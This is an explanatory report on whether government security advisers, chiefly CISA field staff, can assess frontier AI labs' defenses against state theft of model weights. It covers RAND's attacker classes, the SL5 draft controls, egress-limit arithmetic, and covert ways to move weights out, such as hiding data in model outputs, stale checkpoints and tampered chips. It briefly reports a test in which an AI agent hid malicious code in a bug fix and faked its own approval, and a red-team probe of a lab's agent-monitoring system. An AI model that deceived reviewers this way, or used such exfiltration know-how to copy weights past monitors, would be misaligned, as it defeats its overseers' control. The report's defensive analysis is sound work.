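# Can government security advisers judge defenses against nation-state theft of AI model weights?

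## Model weights, state attackers and kinds of security assessment

Government security agencies help private companies defend themselves by publishing guidance, sending advisers to review buildings and networks, and sometimes attacking a company's systems, with its consent, to find weak points. They designed most of this work to counter ordinary crime, physical attacks and the disruption of essential services. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, also need to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer, and the strongest foreign intelligence services may try to steal them. An adviser who knows how to keep ransomware out of a hospital may not know whether a lab could keep its weights from such a service.

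### What the weights are and where copies sit

Training a large language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. RAND (2024), a US research organization, devoted its report *Securing AI Model Weights* to them because they embody every expensive input to a model: data, computing power and research. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief avoids these training costs but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

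Copying a model through its public service yields less than stealing its weights, because the copy is an imitation and not the model itself. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI warned that AI companies in China were copying American models this way, using a method called distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) explains that the copier collects a model's outputs and trains a different model on them. Thieves also target research know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a training technique can leak in a conversation, whereas a company can keep its weights on a limited set of secured servers. That makes weights easier to guard. They are also far quicker to put to use, because a stolen technique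 is valuable only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

Model weights are harder to guard because they exist in more than one copy. RAND counts five environments in which a lab has to protect a model. During training, the weights sit in the memory of a large cluster of chips, and the training software periodically saves them to storage. Researchers load the finished model to study it or train it further. The company's own staff use it internally. The public service runs copies in whichever data centers have the capacity, and in some cases a separate organization runs the model on its own premises. Each environment has its own administrators and its own machine-learning infrastructure, meaning the chips, networks, storage, schedulers and software a lab uses to train and serve a model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, expects the problem to grow. According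 to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic is bringing new computing capacity online at providers whose security varies in maturity.

A developer cannot undo the theft of model weights the way a company can reset stolen passwords or restore files from a backup after a ransomware attack. It cannot recall the copy, switch it off or see what its new owner does with it, and RAND considers it "eminently feasible" to abuse stolen weights without restrictions or monitoring. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control in the same way when they publish weights on purpose. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, citing press reports about models from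 Meta and the French company Mistral. Both leaks became public, but a state that stole a model would have every reason to keep the theft secret.

This changes what counts as good advice. RAND's lowest level of defense includes backup and recovery tools, which are excellent against ransomware. But a backup of the weights is another copy to guard, and a plan for quick recovery does little after the weights are stolen.

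### RAND's classes of attacker and levels of defense

For the 2024 report, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry, frontier AI companies and related fields. They compiled 38 attack vectors, that is, methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. The vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorized code
- compromising existing credentials
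- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, distillation among them
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical intrusion
- supply-chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

The researchers generally required evidence that someone had used an attack method in the real world before they included it. They also included some methods that most of the experts who commented thought were likely to emerge, and some that several experts knew about only from cases that never became public.

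The experts then scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacity categories OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5.

| Attacker class | What an operation of this class amounts to | Matching level of defense |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur attempt: one person with some security expertise spends several days and up to $1,000, with no infrastructure and no access to the target. | SL1 can likely stop amateur attempts. |
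| OC2 | A professional's opportunistic effort: one capable person spends several weeks and up to $10,000, using hacking infrastructure that they already have. | SL2 can likely stop most such efforts. |
| OC3 | A crime syndicate's operation, in which ten experienced professionals spend several months and up to $1 million, or an attempt by an insider with few resources but significant access. | SL3 can likely stop syndicates or insiders. |
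| OC4 | A standard operation by a leading state service: 100 people from several professions spend a year and up to $10 million, with state resources behind them. | SL4 can likely stop most such operations. |
| OC5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable state services: 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge spend years and up to $1 billion. | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. |

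The wording is weaker for the highest security level, SL5. A lab that reached it could plausibly claim, but not promise, to stop most top-priority operations. Stopping only "most" matters more for weights than for other assets, because one successful theft is enough. A defense that stops nine in ten operations of a given class has only about a one-in-three chance of stopping all of ten independent attempts (0.9 to the tenth power is 0.35). RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

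Most companies prepare for commodity threats, attackers who use widely available tools against many targets. The SamSam ransomware, one of RAND's examples, is typical. Between 2015 and 2018, its operators broke into systems whose owners had not installed updates for flaws that researchers had identified in 2010 to 2012. The operators had reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018.

An OC5 attacker, here also called a top-tier state attacker, can have a budget up to a thousand times that of a crime syndicate and can spend years on one target. It does not have to make a profit, so it has less reason to move on to an easier victim when its first attempts fail. It can exploit a stock of zero-days, software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about and which prompt updating does not protect against. It can bribe or blackmail an engineer, or get its own candidate hired. Criminals use insiders too,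 and RAND places disgruntled employees in OC3, but a state has professional agent recruiters and access built up over decades. It can also tamper with equipment or code at a supplier before the lab receives it.

Prices are a poor guide to what would deter such a service. RAND gives the example of an analyst who estimates that a flaw in the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. That price is an obstacle for a criminal, but a state that already owns the flaw can reuse it in its next operation at little extra cost.

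Eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Someone who has spent a career on criminal cases may never have encountered these methods. According to RAND, even some senior security experts do not know about certain tools of the best-resourced states, or assume that they cannot work. The experts RAND interviewed agreed fairly well about weaker attackers but much less about strong ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An official who judges a lab's defenses against states is therefore taking a position on a question that experts dispute, and would have to explain why.

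The class boundaries are also out of date. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) concludes that AI has collapsed the gap in labor and tools that separated state-sponsored operations from individual ones. RAND defined its classes partly by headcount, which is now a weaker measure of what an attacker can do. Supply-chain attacks on software don't require a large organization either. According to ai.rud.is, in tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026 with normal safeguards off, an AI agent registered accounts with an open-source project and submitted a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden inside it. It then used a second account to fake approval of the change. AI does not supply a state's other advantages, such as officers who can recruit an engineer in person or the legal power to intercept communications. The 2024 classes are best read as minimum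 estimates of what each kind of attacker can do, because a small criminal group in 2026 may be able to do some of what RAND reserved for states, and states have the same AI models.

In 2024 RAND judged that no lab could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. But RAND's later report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, finds that developers could already use proven technology to build highly secure facilities for running finished models, if they accepted limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Those limits would be hard for a commercial lab to accept, because it changes its software constantly and sells access over the internet. Training and research would also have to happen in other buildings.

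### Five things called assessment

Officials and companies use the word "assessment" for activities that differ greatly in what they can prove. The weakest is general advice, such as published guidance or a talk with an adviser about good practice. It can raise the standard of a whole industry at low cost, but it establishes nothing about a particular company because the adviser hasn't examined that company.

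In a questionnaire or site survey, an assessor interviews staff, goes through a list of controls, perhaps walks around the building, and ends with recommendations. The assessor learns which controls the staff believe they have and which are plainly missing, but not whether the controls would hold under attack or what the staff have overlooked. For example, if nobody remembers that a researcher left a copy of the weights on an old storage system, nobody will report it.

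In a vulnerability scan, software checks the company's machines against a catalogue of known flaws and misconfigurations. Scans are useful because known flaws are common. RAND cites survey data in which automated scans found known vulnerabilities or security issues on about 40 percent of websites. But a scan covers only the machines it is pointed at, and it will not find bribed engineers or zero-days, which are flaws not yet in any catalogue.

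A red team is a group that the company authorizes to attack it. If the team reaches the weights, a route to them exists. Failure is much harder to interpret, because it shows only that this team did not find a way in during the time it had and under the rules it accepted, which will normally forbid it to blackmail employees or corrupt suppliers. The scale of the test also matters. According to ai.rud.is, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system with which Anthropic monitors its own AI agents, and found several new flaws. The test was productive, but by headcount and time it was an OC2 effort. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, recounts that the startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking control of two employee accounts. The break-in proves that there was a route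 to those accounts, but not that a further route led from them to the weights.

Assurance is a justified statement about how far a defense can be relied on against a named attacker. It needs evidence from all the other activities and an argument that connects that evidence, because strength against one attack method does not make up for weakness against another. This is why RAND's tests become more demanding as the security level rises. SL1 requires only internal reviews. SL3 adds an elite external red team with substantial funding, access to designs and code, and permission to act as an insider. At SL4, the testers need experience with intelligence agencies and must try to extract the weights both manually and with automated tools. SL5 adds an active search for zero-days in the lab's own systems. Even SL5 testing supports only a judgment about likelihood, which becomes outdated as the systems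 and attackers change.

An imaginary lab does well on the first three kinds of assessment. It follows official guidance on passwords, updates and login security. It answers a government questionnaire honestly, and the adviser who visits finds the doors locked and the logs in order. A scan of its network finds no problems. But six months earlier, an engineering team copied the weights to a second cloud provider to test new chips, and nobody deleted the copy. A foreign service pays one of that provider's administrators to copy the file over several weeks, and the theft succeeds even though every document in the lab's assessment folder is accurate.

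The contractor route is real. Ai.rud.is describes how, in April 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, including one that the company had held back from general release. That model was reachable for about two weeks, and Anthropic closed the route on the day it found out. The contractors used the models but did not access the weights. They were ordinary workers with no known link to a state.

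### What Anthropic and outside reviewers say about state attackers

Anthropic says openly which attackers it does not expect to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities, includes a security standard named ASL-3. Under the policy's 2025 text, a model meets this standard if it is "highly protected against non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights". According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the standard at first explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all state-compromised insiders, along with sophisticated insiders who have no state behind them.

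The risk report of August 2026 takes the same position. According to ai.rud.is, it names cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies as the attackers the protections should stop. It puts sophisticated insiders, and state attackers with new chains of zero-days, out of scope. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of stopping those attackers. The company is in a position to know this about itself, and the admission runs against its commercial interest, so it deserves weight. Its statement about competitors is an informed guess, since it presumably has not inspected their internal systems. The report also lists ten controls on the weights, including two-person approval for access and an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. It attaches caveats to six of the ten controls, but redacts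 the caveats and doesn't indicate which six they apply to. There may be good security reasons for that, but outsiders can't use such a list to confirm that the weights are well protected.

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, who has studied how the two companies protect themselves and once worked on the National Security Council, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report.

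The objection is fair. Reviewers who cannot see inside a company can do little more than answer the questionnaire as outsiders, and a rating that reaches the public through two anonymous people is weak evidence of whether the company is "at" a level or "just below" it. But the company concedes the point about state attackers in its own report, so there is little left to dispute there.

The real disagreement is about SL3, and it may come partly from the numbering. ASL-3 and SL3 look alike but cover different attackers. RAND's third class includes insiders as well placed as a senior member of the research team, while Anthropic's standard excludes sophisticated insiders, so a lab could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. *After Mythos*, a 2026 policy memo by Rosen and Covino, goes further and describes most frontier companies as vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states.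 The memo is not independent support for the newspaper's story, because Rosen is a source for both.

Anthropic says it is investing heavily to reach the higher bar. When a lab announces that it has reached that bar, somebody will have to check. One reason to look to governments is that a private tester who works from published cases has seen only a small and unrepresentative part of what state attackers do. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Rosen and Covino therefore want the NSA's AI Security Center to extend its industry partnerships to frontier developers. They also want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body of frontier AI expertise, to work with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies on standards for high-security data centers.

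To judge a lab's defenses, officials would need to understand both how states attack and how the lab's machine-learning infrastructure works. A lab could withstand an OC4 operation but not an OC5 operation, so the question of which officials are able to judge its defenses needs a separate answer for each class. For either class, those officials would have to consider a particular lab, with its actual copies of the weights, staff and suppliers, and give reasons for concluding that it would or would not withstand the operation.

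## What a full assessment would have to check

An official who has to give reasons for a verdict on a lab needs a list of defenses to check. For top-tier state attackers, such a list exists only as a preliminary draft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes 43 safeguards against OC5 operations. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to reach it within six months of deciding to. About 100 engineers and security specialists from labs, government and data-center operators worked on the technical side. The acknowledgments include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. Companies that an assessor might one day judge against this standard therefore helped write it. Their involvement makes its requirements more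 realistic but also gives them a say in how strict those requirements are.

### How the SL5 draft works

The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, the catalog of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The catalog describes each control, or required safeguard, in general terms and often leaves parts blank. An overlay fills in the blanks for one kind of organization and adds guidance. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain actions, which each organization chooses. For labs, the overlay names operations on their protected models and the encryption keys for them. For operations on the weights, at least one approver must hold the highest of five vetting levels.

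The 43 controls come from ten of the catalog's families, including access control, personnel security and supply-chain risk management. Thiergart and colleagues left out most of what a high-security organization would already do, so a lab could meet all 43 controls and still fall short of SL5. They plan to build later versions of the set on the Pentagon's rules for cloud systems that hold secret information.

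The design starts with a network that has no outside connections. This network contains Weight Enclaves, isolated groups of machines that handle everything requiring direct access to the weights, including training, running the model and studying its internals. Research experiments that do not need the weights run elsewhere on the network. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only approved code, and hardware restricts how much data can leave it. Anything over that limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. According to the paper, this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

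The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare. Chip designers have to include security features before a design goes to the factory, so a lab that waits until the chips are on sale is too late to influence them. Builders have to put shielding into the walls during construction. A vetting program needs investigators, procedures and legal advice before it can clear anyone. An assessor who first visits when a model is ready will find most of these decisions already made, so reviewing chip contracts and building plans early may do more good than scanning the network later.

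### What an assessor would ask to see

The wording of each control implies what evidence an assessor would need. For some controls, a competent auditor from another industry could collect that evidence but not judge it.

Two of the catalog's controls, CM-7(5) and SI-7(15), require that a Weight Enclave run only software that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. The signature lets a machine confirm that nobody has altered the software since the lab approved it. An assessor would ask for the list of approved software, the test records, the names of the people who can sign software, and the logs of what the machines refused to run. They would also want to watch a machine reject an unsigned program.

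The harder part of this control is the small programs that do the arithmetic on AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine individually harmless operations to get data out. They suggest either checking the order of operations or bundling them into larger units that the lab has verified, but say it is an open question whether either is feasible for normal training and research. An assessor has to understand how a training job breaks down into operations on a chip to judge a lab's solution. The controls also ban interactive coding inside the enclaves, which many researchers would find hard to give up. An assessor should ask how they work without it and look for exceptions.

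Another group of controls covers the accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run models. SC-49 requires an accelerator to block its host computer from accessing its memory, even when an attacker controls that computer. IA-3 requires the accelerator to prove its identity and the state of its software, which is called attestation. Under SR-5(2), the lab has to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery. An assessor would want the test results, the purchase contracts and the manufacturer's design documents.

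An assessor could not rely on a product label alone, because a lab could truthfully report that it had switched on confidential computing, the general name for protecting data while a chip is working on it, and still fail the control. Thiergart and colleagues report that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on a protected area of the host's processor, which the draft does not accept. They also report that commercial threat models leave out physical attacks.

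Testing a random sample of chips can show that a security feature works as designed, but it is unlikely to catch tampering with only a few of them. Suppose a foreign service has altered 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000, and the lab tests 1,000 at random. The chance that the sample contains any altered chip is about 10 percent (1 minus 0.99 to the tenth power), and the test would still have to detect the alteration. A separate control addresses targeted tampering by calling for physical inspection of critical hardware, with methods such as X-rays. An assessor would need to know which alterations a state service can make to judge whether the inspection could find them.

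PE-19(1) covers emanations, the radio signals and power-line traces that electronic equipment gives off. A well-equipped attacker nearby can sometimes reconstruct data from them. The draft requires shielded rooms based on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms in which staff handle its most sensitive information. Racks that hold protected models must also weaken signals by 100 decibels, cutting their power by a factor of ten billion. The evidence would include construction records and measurements taken with the doors, cables and cooling in place. This work requires hardly any machine-learning knowledge, and officials who accredit classified rooms already do it. But the draft lets a lab's own chief security officer accredit the building, and it lists as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

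A private assessor is worst placed to judge personnel screening (PS-3). Everyone screened fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. For the two highest vetting levels, the lab also interviews the person and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. An assessor would compare the list of people who can reach the weights with the vetting files, and look for contractors and for staff who started before their screening was complete. But a complete file shows only that the lab followed its procedure. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" because a company can use only sources it can lawfully access, and they doubt it is enough against state attackers without government help. They also question how far a lab can monitor staff in states with strict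 privacy laws, such as California. Judging whether the program would catch an employee recruited by a state attacker takes experience in counterintelligence.

### Measures without an explicit standard

Most auditors compare what they find with a published standard, but for some of the most important protections for weights, they would have had no standard to use. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares the 126 measures that RAND recommends for SL2 to SL4 with five existing documents: NIST's catalog, the international standard ISO/IEC 27002, CISA's performance goals, the NSA's guidance on deploying AI systems, and the payment-card industry's rules. It gives no total for the gaps, but lists the most critical measures that lacked a detailed standard, including monitoring of how people and programs interact with the weights,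 confidential computing, and simulated theft by software or human testers. According to the report, existing standards did not cover egress limits either.

A gap of this kind means that assessors have to work out for themselves what good protection looks like. Labs may still have the protection, as Anthropic does with its egress limit. A general standard may also mention a measure but specify little about it. Control SC-7(10) in NIST's catalog already calls for organizations to test whether data can get out, but they decide how often. The SL5 draft sets no interval either, so a lab could run one weak test a year and truthfully say it had done the testing.

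The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a survey of widely used standards, some of which Mitch and colleagues did not examine. The survey covers only data centers that train frontier models and have a single owner and user. It finds that existing standards assume the important traffic crosses the data center's boundary, where the operator can inspect it. In a training cluster, most traffic flows between accelerators, over networks that have no inspection points and at speeds that may be too high for normal monitoring tools. The survey also finds that the standards do not treat weights and checkpoints (copies saved during training) as critical data in their own right.

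Several groups are now trying to fill the gaps. At a NIST workshop in July (NIST, 2026), speakers presented the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3, a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and an ICD 705 overlay for AI data centers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft published the same month, is meant to prepare the way for official guidelines. It covers the computing environment and leaves the building, the supply chain and the staff to other work. According to MATS, a research training program, the SL5 Task Force also plans to build a prototype SL5 data center with frontier labs. If skilled teams attacked the prototype, the results would provide evidence that a written standard cannot.

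### An egress limit, worked through

The egress limit is the best example of a control that looks easy to check. It is appealing because it does not depend on knowing the attacker's method. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 gigabytes (GB) leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. Thiergart and colleagues therefore treat the limit as the protection that should still hold when other defenses have failed and nobody has noticed the attack.

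A hypothetical model has one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, so a full copy takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about 2.2 hours. Capping the connection at 10 megabits per second raises that to 9.3 days. If the model also sends customers 200 GB of answers a day, a thief who could hide stolen data in 1 percent of that output would move 2 GB a day and need 500 days to get a full copy.

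| Size of a full copy | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 2 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB (two bytes per weight) | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 1,000 days |
| 1 TB (one byte per weight) | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 500 days |
| 0.5 TB (half a byte per weight) | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 250 days |

If the cap works and covers every way out, 9.3 days is a hard minimum. The 500-day figure assumes that the lab would notice if more than 1 percent of its output were not genuine answers, which a cap does not establish. The service also could not run under the 10-megabit cap, because sending 200 GB a day takes an average of 18.5 megabits per second. If the lab set its cap just high enough for the service, a terabyte could pass through in five days. For the cap alone to guarantee a year, it would have to be about 250 kilobits per second, or 2.7 GB a day.

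The SL5 draft avoids this problem by excluding public services from the protected network. It is meant mainly for a lab that uses its best models internally for AI research, and it assumes that a model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. Where that assumption fails, according to the draft, a lab needs other controls. So an assessor should ask early whether the lab also sells access to the model it wants to protect. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a way to reduce the conflict. Text compresses very well and weights generally do not, so a lab that compresses its answers can set a lower cap without cutting off its users. An assessor would want to see measurements for the model in question, because how far its weights will compress can't be predicted from the general rule.

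The assessment would also have to check the size of a full copy of the weights. Guo and Tomlinson describe how AI data centers have moved from four- or eight-byte number formats to two-byte and, increasingly, one-byte formats. A lab may keep its main copy at two bytes per weight and calculate its cap from that, even though a one-byte version runs almost as well. The relevant size is that of the smallest version still worth stealing. To find it, assessors would have to read the lab's test results for its smaller versions and decide how much loss of quality a foreign service would accept, which a network specialist would not normally know how to do.

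Copies outside the cap can make the calculation irrelevant. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so training software has to save checkpoints to resume from. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. An assessor has to find out where checkpoints, backups and researchers' copies end up, and whether the cap applies there. The assessor can start with the lab's own inventory, then use storage records and cloud providers' bills to check whether it is complete.

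The limit must also cover all routes combined. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends restricting and monitoring every outbound channel. If five sites hold the model and each is capped at 10 megabits per second, the total is 50 megabits per second, and the minimum time to steal the weights falls to less than two days. Physical media need separate rules because the SL5 draft relies on them for large transfers. The assessor should also find out who can raise the cap, whether hardware or only software enforces it, and how often staff have suspended it for maintenance. With the lab's consent, a team can test all of this by placing a worthless file of the same size in the enclave and trying to get it out.

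Even a verified cap only delays theft, so the lab has to detect and stop it in the meantime. A minimum delay of 9.3 days is useful if the lab would detect the theft and cut the connection within a week, but nearly useless if its staff review the logs once a month. Against an OC5 attacker, who can spend years on one target, even 500 days may be too short unless the model will have lost its value by then. The SL5 draft leaves the bandwidth threshold open, so an assessor has no official number to apply. A cap also doesn't protect research know-how, which, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, can leak in a conversation.

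### How much of this is ordinary security engineering

A skeptic could reply that most of this work is ordinary security engineering, which government advisers already know. The sources support this objection a good deal. NIST says the security of AI systems is "closely intertwined" with that of the computers and networks they run on. RAND said many existing security frameworks laid "strong foundations", and the Foundation for American Innovation considers many of their controls directly applicable. All 43 controls in the SL5 draft begin with text that NIST had already published.

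The guidance that Thiergart and colleagues add to each control is a better test, because it describes what a lab has to do differently. The controls fall into five rough groups when sorted by that guidance, although a few would fit into two.

| What the added guidance is mainly about | Number of controls | Who would be able to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain practice, with a reference to existing NIST guidance | 10 | Supply-chain security specialists |
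| Secure buildings, closed and encrypted networks, staff vetting and two-person approval | 13 | People who run or accredit classified facilities |
| Security features of AI accelerators | 11 | Specialists in chip security |
| Isolation of the weights and limits on what leaves | 4 | Security engineers who know machine-learning infrastructure |
| Screening of incoming data for content that could corrupt or manipulate a model | 5 | Machine-learning researchers who study such attacks |

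By this count the objection holds for 23 of the 43 controls, and a complete standard would raise that share, since most of the missing controls come from existing high-security rules. But 13 of those 23 are ordinary only to people who work with classified facilities. An adviser who normally helps hospitals and water companies would rarely have measured a room's shielding or looked for a recruited agent among the staff.

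The other 20 controls require knowledge of AI chips or models. No assessor could honestly give a lab full marks on the five that deal with incoming data, because Thiergart and colleagues regard reliably detecting such content as an unsolved research problem. Counting controls also treats them all as equally important, but the egress limit is the one that must work when the others fail. The ordinary controls still matter a great deal, because a state attacker will use an unpatched server or a forgotten backup if one is available. A conventional adviser can find many of those weaknesses, but finding none would not show that the weights are safe.

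Official AI guidance may not be designed for state attackers either. In a January outline for its AI overlays, NIST (2026) assumed that an organization already had the controls in the moderate baseline of NIST's catalog. That is a reasonable starting point for most users of AI, but it is much less strict than the rules for secret information that the SL5 draft builds on. If a lab reported following NIST's AI overlays, an assessor would learn little about its defenses against an OC5 operation.

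### Five requirements for an assessor

To reach a justified verdict on a lab's defenses against top-tier state attackers, an assessing body needs:

- knowledge of the methods that such attackers use, including methods that have never become public
- knowledge of machine-learning infrastructure, from accelerators and checkpoints to the way researchers work
- deep access to the lab's systems, code, contracts, staff records and suppliers, with permission to attempt a theft
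- enough time and people to examine the whole system and to return when it changes
- freedom to report a bad result to somebody who can act on it

The main argument for using government advisers is that they know how states attack. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, proposes quarterly test attacks on important AI systems, led by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA. He argues that these agencies can use techniques that commercial testers cannot replicate. That would help them judge defenses against hardware tampering, signals leaking from equipment and the recruitment of insiders, but not work out how small a useful copy of a model can be.

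Government's own expertise in machine-learning infrastructure is in doubt. Mitch and colleagues warn that officials may lack the technical expertise to write security requirements for AI and keep them current. Checking whether a lab meets the requirements takes similar expertise. Comer and Young (2026) applied a structured method of security analysis to an AI data center facing state attackers, and concluded that they could refine the analysis accurately only with subject-matter experts. Giving a generalist a better questionnaire would therefore not solve the problem.

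The assessor needs more access than most companies would offer a visitor. Interviews alone would not reveal any of the important facts about the egress limit. The assessor also needs configuration files, storage records and test results, and has to be able to choose what to examine. Some of the evidence belongs to chip manufacturers and cloud providers, and the lab may not be able to promise their cooperation.

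Nevo writes that leading labs can have codebases of up to billions of lines. At an assumed 1,000 lines an hour, one person would need about 500 working years to read a billion lines. Software can do much of the reading, but people still have to decide which parts protect the weights and whether the results make sense. The assessment would also have to continue after the first visit. Guo and Tomlinson observe that traditional audits capture one point in time while AI systems change constantly, and they call for automated, real-time logging. An assessor would need access to those logs between visits and staff to read them.

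A verdict means little unless the assessor is free to report a failure. A chief security officer who certifies their own building, as the SL5 draft allows, has an interest in passing it. An outside assessor may have the same interest if the lab pays for the work or can end a voluntary review that is going badly. The details of a weakness should stay secret until the lab has fixed it, but the assessor must be able to tell a regulator, a government customer or the company's board that the lab failed.

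No single organization has to meet all of these requirements. An intelligence agency could supply knowledge of state methods, and engineers on loan from industry could supply knowledge of AI systems, as long as both groups worked on the same evidence. An organization that meets only some of the requirements can still judge a narrower question. For example, officials who accredit classified rooms could say whether a building meets its shielding specification, but they would have no basis for saying whether someone could steal the weights over the network.

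## Field advisers of the US cybersecurity agency, CISA

When an American company asks the federal government for security advice, the government usually sends a field adviser from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). CISA defends the networks of civilian government departments and helps the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, hospitals and water utilities, to defend theirs. With few exceptions, it cannot require a company to accept that help.

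*Cybersecurity* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Information technology is one of them, so a frontier lab could ask for a visit from a CISA adviser. But the legal definition of critical infrastructure is a poor fit for weight theft. It covers systems so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would seriously harm the country, and a lab keeps working after its weights are copied.

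### What the two adviser corps do

Protective security advisers, whom CISA was recruiting in September 2026, deal with buildings and sites. Each adviser covers a district, surveys facilities with the owners' consent, helps plan security for major public events, supports training on homemade bombs and responds to disasters. Their outreach includes community and faith groups. Applicants need experience in the physical security and resilience of infrastructure. Advisers also talk to organizations about cyber defense, but applicants don't need experience in it.

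The advisers mainly use the Infrastructure Survey Tool, a questionnaire they work through with a facility's staff. It covers fences, cameras and guards; how the site manages security and shares information; and its dependence on outside services such as electricity, water and communications. The owner receives scores to compare with those of similar facilities.

Cybersecurity advisers deal with networks and work alongside CISA's cybersecurity state coordinators, who have similar duties. CISA's September job advertisement for coordinators lists visits to infrastructure owners, risk assessments, security reviews, and a good deal of coalition-building and public speaking. Applicants need experience with security frameworks, audits, compliance and large IT projects.

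In a Cyber Resilience Review, which takes about a day, an adviser asks how an organization manages its equipment, software changes, known flaws, suppliers and incidents, and how it would keep an essential service running through a disruption. A company can also sign up for free scans of the machines it exposes to the internet. CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals are a baseline that includes replacing default passwords, requiring a second step at login, keeping an inventory of equipment, fixing flaws that attackers already exploit and backing up systems.

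These are the right questions for a hospital, and asking them would have revealed the unpatched systems that the SamSam operators exploited. But they do not cover how long it would take to steal a very large file, such as a model's weights.

### What an adviser could judge at a frontier lab

An adviser's visit to a lab would still produce useful findings, mostly about the outer layers of its protection.

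| Layer of protection | What a field adviser could judge | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Building perimeter | Fences, doors, cameras, guards and visitor procedures | Whether equipment gives off signals that a state could read from nearby |
| Power, cooling and communications | Whether the site would keep running if a supply failed | Almost everything about theft, which needs no outage |
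| Accounts and internet-facing machines | Default passwords, login security and known flaws | Whether the lab could withstand zero-days |
| Inventory and suppliers | Whether the lab keeps an inventory and reviews its suppliers' security | Whether the inventory includes every checkpoint and researcher's copy |
| Staff | Whether the lab screens people before giving them access | Whether screening would catch an employee whom a foreign service had recruited |
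| Accelerators and approved software | Whether a written policy exists | Whether the chips and the software on them enforce it |
| Egress limit | Whether the lab has set a cap | Whether the cap covers every route, and how small a useful copy could be |

The last column contains most of what matters against a top-tier state attacker. The advisers could not fill it in because they meet none of the five requirements for an assessor.

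The advisers' knowledge of nation-state methods comes mainly from what the government is willing to share with infrastructure owners. CISA requires field staff to be able to obtain a security clearance, which allows them to see secrets but does not give them experience with foreign intelligence operations. Neither advertisement lists counterintelligence experience as a qualification.

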